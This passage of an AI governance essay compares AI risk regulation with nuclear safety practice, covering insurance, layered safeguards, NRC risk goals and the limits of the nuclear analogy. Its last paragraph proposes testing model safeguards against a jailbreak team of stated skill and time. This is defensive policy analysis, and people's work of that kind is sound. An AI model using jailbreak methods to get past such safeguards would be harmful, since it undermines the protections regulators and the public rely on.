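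Under compulsory insurance, an insurer rather than the provider would price the risk before release. The insurer would have the same range as everyone else, in this case an expected loss of €1 million to €100 million a year. It could charge a premium near the top of the range, cap its cover well below €10 billion or refuse the business. A high premium would therefore reflect the insurer's uncertainty and would not be evidence of a high risk. Insurers could still be useful as inspectors, because they lose money if they check a client's safeguards carelessly.

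Kolt recommends combining measures that don't all fail for the same reason. Several of these designs depend on the same tests. If testers fail to bring out a dangerous ability, a model can stay below its capability threshold, pass its approval tests and receive a reassuring disclosure report. Incident reports and liability don't depend on those tests, so they add more protection than a fourth rule based on the same score would. But both apply only after something has gone wrong, so they are poor substitutes for the other measures when the first failure could be catastrophic.

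### How nuclear regulators use uncertain estimates

Nuclear regulators have worked with doubtful probabilities for half a century. After the 1978 review found that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its uncertainty, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the method but limited its use. It now calls its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". A probability estimate can show which pump or valve matters most, or whether a proposed rule is worthwhile, but a plant must still have backup systems and a containment building no matter how low its calculated risk is.

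One of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's numerical goals is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. If the ordinary risk is about five in 10,000 a year, the reactor may add one in two million. Koessler and colleagues note that the commission uses its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. This is close to what they want for AI, where risk estimates would help set the rules without deciding each release. Britain treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

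*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that draws on nuclear regulation, finds the research on domestic safety rules "quite optimistic" about borrowing from it. That optimism is justified when rough estimates are used to find weak points and compare safeguards, since neither use requires an accurate figure for total risk. It is much less justified when the aim is to estimate the total. Engineers can divide a reactor into parts with known failure rates, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network doesn't divide into such parts, and that an AI system can fail in new ways that no diagram includes. They compare assessing an AI system to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

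Nuclear engineers can also check their totals against experience, at least roughly. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the common target for older plants of one per 10,000. If 50 leading AI models were in use at any time, it would take 400 years to accumulate as many model-years, and few models stay in use for more than a year or two.

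Deliberate attacks cause much of the difficulty with language models, and nuclear regulators handle such attacks without relying on a probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the attackers that a plant must be able to repel, including their numbers, weapons and possible inside help, and tests the guards with mock assaults. An AI regulator could similarly require a model's safeguards to withstand a team of stated skill, with stated tools, for a stated number of hours. AISI's testers already measure how long their jailbreaks take, so this requirement would be testable before release. The public would still be exposed to attackers more capable than those specified, and the regulator would have to revise the specification often as new tools made attackers faster.
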